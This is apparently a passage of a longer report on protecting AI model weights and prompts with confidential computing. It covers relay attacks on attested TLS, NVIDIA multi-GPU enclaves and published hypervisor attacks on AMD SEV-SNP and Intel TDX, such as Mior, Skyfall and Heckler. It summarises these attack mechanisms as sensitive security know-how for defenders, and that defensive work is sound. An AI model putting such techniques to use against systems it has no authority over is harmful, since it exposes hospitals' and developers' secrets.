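The hospital still has to connect to the enclave it has checked. It uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret, and the server signs a record of the exchange with its private key. Both sides then use the shared secret to derive the keys that encrypt the data.

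Attested TLS adds the attestation report to this process. Several designs put the report in the handshake, so that the hospital's software can check the server before sending any data. The report identifies an enclave, but the hospital also needs to know that its connection ends in that enclave. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors showed that existing designs did not guarantee this.

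*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, both of which send the attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The hospital then learns that it has reached a genuine enclave with the right software, but not whose enclave it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine running the same software.

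In a relay attack, the attacker's own machine takes part in the connection and presents a genuine enclave's report as its own. For their second result in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that a server could put in the report's free field to tie the report to a connection. None prevented relay attacks.

| Value in the report | Where designers used it |
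|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | None named |
| An "early exporter", computed from the client's opening message | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
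| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early draft internet standard |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They asked whether this statement always holds:

*Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y*

The team tested this statement: if the client accepts the report *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server issued *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* are the same. If they can differ, there are two connections with an attacker in between. The test covered three secrets, from weakest to strongest: the Diffie-Hellman shared secret, the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data. A report made during the handshake cannot be tied to the third, because that key does not exist yet.

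If the hospital relies on a nonce alone, an attacker can easily defeat the check without stealing any key. The attacker accepts the hospital's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave and passes the resulting report back. The report is valid and contains the right nonce, so the hospital sends its patient notes to the attacker's machine.

Adding the server's public key to the report makes the attack much harder. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, used this method. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, explains that the server created a new key pair for every connection and put *SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)* in the report. An attacker now needs the matching private key from inside the enclave. With that key, the attacker can run its own Diffie-Hellman exchange with the hospital and sign the handshake as the enclave, and every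 check passes.

Such a key could leak through a software bug, a side channel or a faulty installation procedure. It could also be guessable. Sardar and colleagues point to certain AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success (CVE-2025-62626), although they do not claim that this exposed any attested TLS system.

Engineers disagree about how much a leaked key matters. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea, who co-wrote one of the criticised drafts, asked why the analysis considered only the leak of this one key when an attacker might obtain others. Sardar replied that a key can leak briefly, or while an operator is installing it. Mihalcea's objection is partly persuasive, since an attacker who can freely read the enclave's memory could take the prompts directly. The relay attack matters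 most when only the signing key leaks, because attestation should then have added a second barrier but did not.

### How vendors and standards bodies responded

Sardar's team first notified a vendor in October 2025. The flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The official record, MITRE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), rates the attack as highly complex, which is consistent with the attacker having to extract a key.

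Cocos AI acknowledged the problem and changed its design in version 0.9.0. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes the new method. After the client and server complete the TLS handshake, the client sends a nonce. The server derives a value from the connection's secrets and the nonce, hashes that value together with its public key, and puts the result in the report. An attacker between two connections has different secrets for each, so the genuine enclave's report no longer matches what the client computes.

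Even a sound design can be implemented incorrectly. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two critical advisories about its in-handshake attestation, one of them for an AMD verifier that could accept a report with an empty binding field. In September another vendor, Privasys, moved attestation from during the handshake to after it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July. Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable in September. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the review did not use formal methods.

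Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, recommends avoiding attested handshakes altogether. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, its vice president of engineering, Van Lare (2026), argues that the flaw lies in the protocols, not the hardware. He proposes attesting the enclave first, then giving it a secret to authenticate later connections. This resembles the developer's key service, and it stops a machine without the secret from posing as the enclave. But if the key service delivers the secret by encrypting it to a public key in the attestation report, security again depends on the matching private key staying inside the enclave.

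*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese security company NSFOCUS and elsewhere, presents TLSLatch, which is meant to secure existing services without changing them. TLSLatch attests that the server's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange originated inside the protected machine. It holds back outgoing traffic, including prompts, until the check succeeds.

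The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this problem called *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Its charter calls for a standard that ties fresh attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without altering TLS, and for formal analysis alongside the drafting. Two main proposals compete. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) keeps attestation in the handshake, and the revised draft adds a later round for repeat checks. Sardar and colleagues say the in-handshake part remains open to relay attacks because the attestation report does not depend on any shared secret. Sardar presented the rival proposal, which attests after the handshake, and so has a stake in the dispute.

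At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland said his formal analysis of that rival protocol showed that repeated attestations over one connection do not by themselves prove that the same device produced them all. By late September 2026, the IETF group had adopted neither protocol, only a document on security goals and use cases. Without a finished standard to ask for, the developer and the hospital had to ask their supplier which connection secrets, if any, went into the report.

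## Does the protection extend across many GPUs?

The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the protection ended at the edge of each GPU, those results would be exposed. NVIDIA has extended the protection in stages, first to eight GPUs with unencrypted links between them and then to eight with encrypted links. The company now advertises protection for a rack of 72.

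### Why large models depend on the links

The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up a terabyte, so they would need 13 H100s, more than an eight-GPU server holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, as 183 gigabytes. Six B200s would hold the weights, with a little space left for working data.

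One common way to split a model, called tensor parallelism, divides the weights of each layer among the GPUs. A layer multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*. With eight GPUs, each can hold one slice of the weights and the matching slice of the inputs:

*Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈*

Each GPU computes one term of a sum, and the GPUs then exchange their results over NVLink to add them up. A typical language model needs two such sums per layer, so a 60-layer model needs 120 for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates.

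These terms depend on the prompt, so anyone who records them could learn something about the hospital's patient notes. The weights are less exposed while the model answers questions, because each GPU loads its own slice over PCIe and keeps it. Training is riskier for the developer because the GPUs exchange updates to the weights and, in some setups, the weights themselves.

| Link or memory | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72, as advertised |
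|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Protected |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, for all 72 GPUs |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host but unencrypted | Closed to the host; NVIDIA does not claim encryption | Protected; NVIDIA does not specify encryption |
| Server to server | Software must encrypt | Software must encrypt | Outside the advertised area once traffic leaves the rack |

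### Eight Hopper GPUs with unencrypted links

NVIDIA's early software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVLink and the NVSwitches, the chips that connect each GPU to all the others, lay outside the trusted boundary. GPUs that wanted to cooperate would therefore have to encrypt everything they sent each other. Gu and colleagues describe how this would work:

1. Each pair of GPUs agrees on a key. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs.
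2. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a staging buffer in the small part of GPU memory that stays open.
3. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

To encrypt data sent between GPUs over NVLink, the system would have to route it through the copy engines. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this detour adds delay and can slow some workloads. NVIDIA therefore introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it unencrypted. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs stays encrypted.

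In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA limits this mode to air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches. The operator must assign all twelve chips to one virtual machine, so a cloud company cannot divide the server among customers. Programs must also use NVIDIA's own communication library, NCCL, to move data between GPUs.

Because the virtual machine controls the switches as well as the GPUs, software on the host should have no ordinary way to read NVLink traffic. The remaining risk is mainly physical. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent confirmed that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink, but said an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it because NVLink is proprietary. The respondent added that the attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, which could corrupt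 data or slow the server enough for the customer to notice.

The respondent called Protected PCIe mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". Reading the traffic is difficult, but a well-funded state could build its own decoding equipment, and the mode would not stop it from reading the traffic then. NVIDIA supplies a separate attestation verifier for Protected PCIe, so the hospital should decide in advance whether its policy accepts this mode.

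### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware built into NVLink. A respondent in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, explained that this hardware works at close to the link's full speed. The GPUs therefore no longer need to send the data through their copy engines.

The hardware supported protection across multiple GPUs before the software did. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that joins up to eight Blackwell GPUs over encrypted NVLink. According to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each confidential virtual machine could still use only one B200. A user in the forum thread tried eight and found that NVLink did not appear. A later post in the thread reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption under version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

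By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run eight B200s in one confidential virtual machine with driver 595 and encrypted NVLink, with some loss of speed. Confidential mode blocks NVSwitch multicast, which normally copies one GPU's message to several others at once, so software that relies on it has to use another method. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the same limit of eight GPUs for the newer B300 servers.

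In some deployments, an operator cannot protect only some of a server's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run confidential containers on Kubernetes, requires the operator to put every GPU on the host into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A customer who needs four protected GPUs on an eight-GPU server therefore has to take all eight.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

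Sources disagree about whether the B200 also encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that data and weights stay encrypted there, but their study measured speed and explicitly excluded security testing.

NVIDIA's documents do not support the claim. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both bring data into protected memory and decrypt it before processing. They also mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion. But they do not describe any encryption of the B200's memory chips. NVIDIA's release notes list encrypted memory traffic as a feature of the RTX PRO 6000 but not of the B200.

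The developer should therefore assume that the B200, like the H100, holds the weights unencrypted.

### A whole rack as one protected area

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs. On its product page, NVIDIA advertises "a unified security domain" that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. According to VentureBeat, the rack, announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, encrypts every connection and is the first system to offer confidential computing at this scale.

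Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. NVIDIA announced that major server makers had begun full-scale production. The British company Nscale has also switched on its first Vera Rubin servers, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*.

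However, a rack can run without its confidential mode, so these deliveries do not show whether customers can use rack-wide protection. NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin as supporting confidential computing, but the GPU table in *Supported Platforms*, which includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, has no Rubin GPU. The developer should treat rack-wide protection as an advertised feature until a supplier can produce an attestation report from a rack running in confidential mode.

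The design would also concentrate trust in NVIDIA, which makes both the processors and the GPUs in the rack. Anyone who stole its signing keys might therefore be able to forge evidence for the entire enclave.

### Trusted I/O

NVLink encryption does not remove the staging buffers between the processor and the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that, because of these buffers, programmers must decide which data to protect and may miss some.

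Trusted I/O would let the GPU read and write private memory directly. It relies on three protocols:

- SPDM, which the H100 already uses, identifies the device and sets up keys.
- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware and detects changes to it.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine admits a device to its protected area and later releases it.

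Gu and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine and starts attestation by contacting a security component inside the GPU.
2. A trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine makes the final decision to accept or reject the GPU.
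4. If it accepts, the GPU can access private memory. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks devices' memory requests, blocks any request outside the area assigned to that GPU.

Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In Intel's design, the TDX module controls which private memory addresses the GPU's requests can reach, and a marker in each PCIe packet identifies trusted traffic. AMD's IOMMU instead looks up each device's security status in a table.

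The developer has to trust the GPU more with trusted I/O than with staging buffers. A GPU running malicious firmware can reach only the virtual machine's shared pages when staging buffers are used, but trusted I/O lets it reach private memory. Intel's design adds the device to the virtual machine's trusted computing base. The wider access adds little risk for the weights, which the GPU has to hold anyway, but more for other secrets in private memory, such as the key that authenticates the server to the hospital.

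The link encryption can also have flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, warns that an attacker with physical or low-level access to an IDE link may be able to make the receiver accept stale or corrupted data. The operating system might not notice, because IDE works at a lower level. Manufacturers have to implement a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard, and operators have to install the resulting firmware updates.

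Every component on the path must support trusted I/O, including any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU. In 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access as a future option for the B200. Gu and colleagues note that driver 590 still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first parts of trusted I/O support, PCIe link encryption and device authentication, in version 6.19 in February 2026, and developers planned to add more in later versions.

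A newer kernel does not by itself eliminate staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid's test system ran Linux 7.0.9 and driver 595, and its GPUs still used them. In October 2026 Intel announced plans to add trusted I/O to TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* in Tom's Hardware. The developer should expect a server rented in late 2026 to use staging buffers too, unless the supplier documents a working configuration that avoids them.

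### Traffic between servers

The protection usually doesn't extend beyond a single server. A trillion-parameter model on H100s has to be split across multiple servers, as does any training run that needs more GPUs than one server holds.

AI clusters often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. The likely reason is that the network card lies outside the protected area, so the GPU's firewall has to block it. Software in the virtual machines must then encrypt the traffic, and an intermediate result takes a longer route:

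1. The first GPU encrypts the result and puts it in a staging buffer. Its virtual machine decrypts it in private memory.
2. The virtual machine encrypts the result again, for example with TLS, and passes the ciphertext to the network card through another staging buffer.
3. The virtual machine on the second server decrypts the result and encrypts it a third time for its own GPU, which decrypts it into protected memory.

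A single transfer between servers therefore takes three encryptions and three decryptions, most of them on the servers' processors. A transfer over encrypted NVLink takes one of each, in dedicated hardware. Asad and Grunseid consider transfers between servers structurally harder in confidential mode, but they did not measure the overhead.

The problem also affects models that fit on one server. Some operators use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, and these groups may be on different servers. The first group has to send its KV cache to the second. This cache stores intermediate results calculated from the whole prompt, so for the hospital it is as sensitive as the patient notes.

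The two virtual machines also have to verify each other's attestation before they share keys, and a relay attack on attested TLS could work against them as it could against the hospital. The developer could also isolate the internal network if it owned the cluster, but on rented servers the provider controls that network.

### Accelerators from other manufacturers

Developers who use other AI chips have fewer options. The blogger elsiejang1 surveyed public documentation in early 2026 for *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* and concluded that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself.

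| Accelerator | What it offered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | A protected link to a confidential virtual machine, through SEV-TIO | An enclave on the GPU |
| Google TPU, version 7 | Secure boot and a hardware root of trust; confidential virtual machines on the CPU | A confidential mode and memory encryption on the chip |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation through Amazon's Nitro system; attestation of software before it decrypts the weights | Memory encryption on the chip; Nitro Enclaves cover only the CPU |

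The H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, as the Google and Amazon chips do, so the lack of memory encryption alone does not put those chips behind NVIDIA. The H100 stands out because it combines a firewall around its memory, an encrypted link to the virtual machine and an attestation report from the GPU. AMD's approach protects the link but, according to elsiejang1, depends on the security of the processor's enclave, which researchers have attacked successfully.

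A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and said the company might add it to its roadmap if demand grew. In 2024, Google DeepMind had named TPUs with confidential computing as part of the highest security level in its safety framework. AMD has emphasised open standards for the links between chips in its Helios rack, according to VentureBeat, while NVIDIA builds confidential computing into each component.

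These differences matter most to developers who use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can look for it on the least protected hardware. A developer can keep its most sensitive models on chips with confidential computing, but elsiejang1 notes that this becomes harder as the range of hardware grows.

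## Has the barrier held against a hostile hypervisor?

The barrier has not held reliably. Researchers have broken into confidential virtual machines many times using only software on the host, most recently in November 2026. The GPU's half of the enclave has a better record, though outsiders have been able to test less of it. That better record helps the developer little, because anyone who controls the virtual machine also controls the GPU attached to it.

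An attacker can get at the host without working for the data-centre company. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside a guest virtual machine. The flaw affects AMD servers with nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run further virtual machines. If a confidential virtual machine is running on such a server, its private memory should look like ciphertext to the intruder. Other researchers have attacked that protection.

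### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

Gu and colleagues logged the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and a single H100, and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, to find out what a hostile host can see. They identified six paths. Encryption covered the bulk data on the paths they could inspect, but headers, completion signals and timing leaked some information.

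| Path | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | The driver's requests to the GSP and its replies | Headers and queue positions; possibly the order of commands |
| GSP memory transfers | Small transfers for the driver | The approximate size of larger transfers, from their timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | When a new fault occurs |
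| Unified memory | Data that moves between CPU and GPU memory | SEC2's command queue and completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Commands to overwrite freed memory | The commands, which it cannot alter undetected, and the completion signals, which it can |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and programs | Unknown |

The management path has the clearest weakness. The host can read each command's header and the pointers that mark which message comes next, so it can tell when the driver sends commands and when the GPU answers. It might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers, which Gu and colleagues consider a partial loss of integrity.

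The timing leak is smaller. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP while a virtual machine ran. The fixed overhead of each request hid the size of transfers from 8 to 256 bytes, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

The host could in principle use SEC2's exposed queue to point the GPU at a malicious list of commands, although the signature check may stop the GPU from running it. A forged completion signal could also make the driver treat some memory as erased before the GPU has erased it. The leftover data would probably stay within the same enclave, because the GPU wipes its memory at reset before another virtual machine can use it.

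None of these leaks gives the host the developer's weights or the hospital's patient notes. But both travel over the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not assess, so the lack of a known leak there is only weak evidence that the path is secure. Their two test systems used versions 550 and 570 of NVIDIA's driver, which are older than the 595 version in use by mid-2026. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but mention no reply in their paper. They recommend encrypting the headers as well as the commands, and making response times uniform.

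### Why a broken virtual machine opens the GPU

An attacker who controls the hypervisor and defeats the CPU's protection does not also need a flaw in the GPU. With read access to the virtual machine's private memory, the attacker could take the session keys stored there and decrypt whatever passes through the staging buffers. With write access, the attacker could change the serving software so that it copies the weights back out of the GPU.

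Gu and colleagues add that many published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, such as code injection, assume that the attacker can already run programs on the victim's GPU. The enclave normally prevents this, but an attacker inside the virtual machine could do it.

### Mior

AMD's server processors contain a security co-processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which sets up SEV-SNP when the server starts and later signs the attestation reports. During setup, it fills in the Reverse Map Table, the ownership table that keeps the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages. The PSP reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network of connections inside the chip.

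*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that sends the PSP's writes to the wrong place. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team redirected them to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. The researchers believe the PSP reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

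The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. In the first test, the team enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then used the PSP's debug commands to read and change the machine's memory. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an AMD EPYC 9135. In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the PSP signed a report that described the harmless software. A developer who trusted such a report would give the attacker's program the key to its weights.

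Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and a PCIe device such as a graphics card. AMD treats the BIOS as hostile in its threat model, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attack. The data-centre company that rents out the server controls all three. An outsider who had taken over only the hypervisor would still need a way to change the BIOS.

AMD's optional ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even encrypted memory, did not prevent either result. The team tested only one chip, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. It thinks older Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but had no setup that let it change their BIOS.

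### Skyfall

A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in the same week as Mior. The attack exploits a shortcut in the processor's cache, which uses a short hash of an address to guess where the data is. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose an address of its own whose hash matches that of a protected one. The processor may then briefly use the protected data before it has checked the full address.

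The attacker also needs the secret to be in the cache. The Hacker News reports that if the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves part of the machine's saved state in the cache without the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered register values (the numbers a processor is working on) and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could reach the same point with SEV-Step, an existing technique for advancing a virtual machine a little at a time.

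Skyfall needs control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. It is less powerful than Mior because it leaks data but does not let the attacker change memory or forge reports. The leak may still be enough to steal a model, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and can decrypt a terabyte of weights.

AMD lists firmware for Mior and microcode (low-level code inside the processor) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers complete platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Both attacks became public in the week of 13 November, before the platform firmware for Mior was due.

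### The run of earlier breaks

Mior was the fifth published attack in about thirteen months on the way the PSP sets up or manages SEV-SNP. Each had a different cause:

- In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* showed that data waiting in the main processor's caches could overwrite part of the ownership table after the PSP had set it up.
- *Fabricked* (2026) misrouted the PSP's writes so that they never reached the table.
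- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, tricked the PSP into changing protected chip settings on the hypervisor's behalf.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the PSP work from out-of-date memory, which let the hypervisor forge the record that holds a virtual machine's security policy.

BreakFAST and Staleus need only hypervisor privileges, and both succeeded every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. Both can turn on debugging in a virtual machine whose owner has forbidden it. A relying party that checks the debug setting before releasing its keys therefore can't be sure debugging will stay off.

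Another attack targets the memory encryption. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, explain that SEV-SNP combines each block of data with a value that depends on its address. In simplified form:

*C = AES_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a*

Here *P* is the data, *C* the ciphertext, *K* the key and *T_a* the value for address *a*. Unlike the AES-GCM encryption on the PCIe link, the formula has no message counter, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. The hypervisor can move encrypted pages to other addresses, and Heracles uses this for a chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker compares the ciphertext of known values with that of a secret.

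*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, exploits simultaneous multithreading, often called hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core. The attack corrupts the stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its temporary data. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers say an attacker could use it to steal keys and passwords from the virtual machine.

Attacks have also broken Intel's TDX. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) used false interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and handle an event) from the hypervisor against both AMD and Intel machines. The researchers bypassed authentication and gained root access (full administrator rights) inside the virtual machine, as SecurityWeek reported.

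Gu and colleagues also list TDXdown, TDXploit and TELESCOPE. The first two involve single-stepping, in which the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction to observe each one separately. TELESCOPE uses the performance counters of a neighbouring core.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker needed | What the attacker obtained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler (2024) | AMD and Intel | Hypervisor | Root access in the virtual machine | Linux kernel patches |
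| TDXdown (2024) | Intel | Hypervisor | Single-stepping and instruction counts | Firmware or microcode updates |
| TDXploit (2025) | Intel | Hypervisor | Single-stepping and cache leaks | Firmware or microcode updates |
| Heracles (2025) | AMD | Hypervisor | Secrets inferred from ciphertext | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 should block it |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | AMD | Hypervisor | Control of part of the ownership table | AMD firmware |
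| StackWarp (2026) | AMD | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Control over a program's execution | AMD patches from July 2025 |
| TELESCOPE (2026) | Intel | Hypervisor | Data leaked through performance counters | Firmware or microcode updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD | Control of the host during start-up | Read and write access, forged reports | AMD firmware from November 2025 |
| BreakFAST (2026) | AMD | Hypervisor | Debug access, forged reports | AMD bulletin of May 2026 |
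| Staleus (2026) | AMD | Hypervisor | Read and write access | AMD firmware from November 2025 |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD | Hypervisor | Register values and a disk key | AMD microcode from August 2026 |
| Mior (2026) | AMD | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Read and write access, forged reports | AMD firmware from August 2026 |

The table lists more attacks on AMD than on Intel, but that does not mean Intel is safer. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP at the root of its security. However, Giersfeld and colleagues, discussing BreakFAST, say researchers have not fully studied the co-processors and internal connections in Intel's chips, so similar flaws could exist there. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 11 November that Intel had disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software. Intel's and AMD's advisories that month together covered more than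 200 vulnerabilities, some still without a fix.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through timing, memory access patterns or other traces of a computation. Processor manufacturers promise much less protection against side channels. In *SNPeek*, its reply to a paper on such attacks, AMD classes all the demonstrated techniques as known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model. It adds that Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext and performance counters from the hypervisor. For the remaining side channels, AMD advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret. It repeated the advice in *TDXRay* (2026), its response to research on Intel's TDX.

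Programmers of encryption libraries routinely follow this advice, but it is hard to apply to a whole AI service. Before a model processes a patient note, for example, software on the CPU has to split the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in a table. The entries it reads depend on the text, so a hypervisor that could observe those reads might learn something about the note.

Several papers from 2026 describe leaks between customers who share GPU hardware, but none of them tested a GPU enclave. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put the attacker and the victim on separate GPUs in one server. The attacker repeatedly timed reads of its own data in main memory. These reads slowed down when the victim's GPU was using the same memory controller, and the attacker could estimate from the length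 of each slowdown how much text a language model had written. The estimates ranked the outputs by length almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). The attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5 percent, if the model's refusals were shorter than its answers.

Song and colleagues describe a setup with ordinary workstation and server GPUs, without confidential mode. The leak appeared when the model continually moved data from the GPU to main memory, but a production system with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack worked on only about two thirds of new victim processes. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

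Confidential mode might not stop this leak, because it sends all traffic between the CPU and the GPU through staging buffers in main memory. But a hostile hypervisor would hardly need such an indirect method, because it can watch the buffers directly and estimate the length of an answer from the number and size of the transfers.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA CPU and GPU in one module. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the counters that determine when data moves into GPU memory. A spy in one partition could identify the language model running in another and estimate the length of its prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA told the researchers it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse.

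The setup that Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe did not use confidential mode either. Its customers ran in containers, a lighter form of separation than virtual machines, and shared one GPU driver. In a GPU enclave, each virtual machine has its own driver, so the part of the attack that relies on a shared driver should not carry over directly.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack much more powerful than a side channel. The attack uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, to take over an NVIDIA RTX A6000. An ordinary GPU program could then read other programs' data, including model weights, and eventually gain full control of the server.

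GPUBreach does not apply to the enclaves discussed here. It targets the RTX A6000, an older workstation card with GDDR6 memory and no confidential mode, and assumes that error correction is off. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory inside the GPU package, and nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on such memory when Lin and colleagues wrote. However, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several GPU generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, so it remains unclear whether newer cards are vulnerable.

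### A weak guarantee, or a barrier under repair?

The record gives reason for pessimism. AMD fixed the flaws behind RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, but Mior still worked. The Mior paper says its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and was already present in firmware from before the Fabricked fix. In July 2026, a Zen 5 server with every available update was still vulnerable to Mior. The developer would have seen a valid attestation report and had no way to detect the attack.

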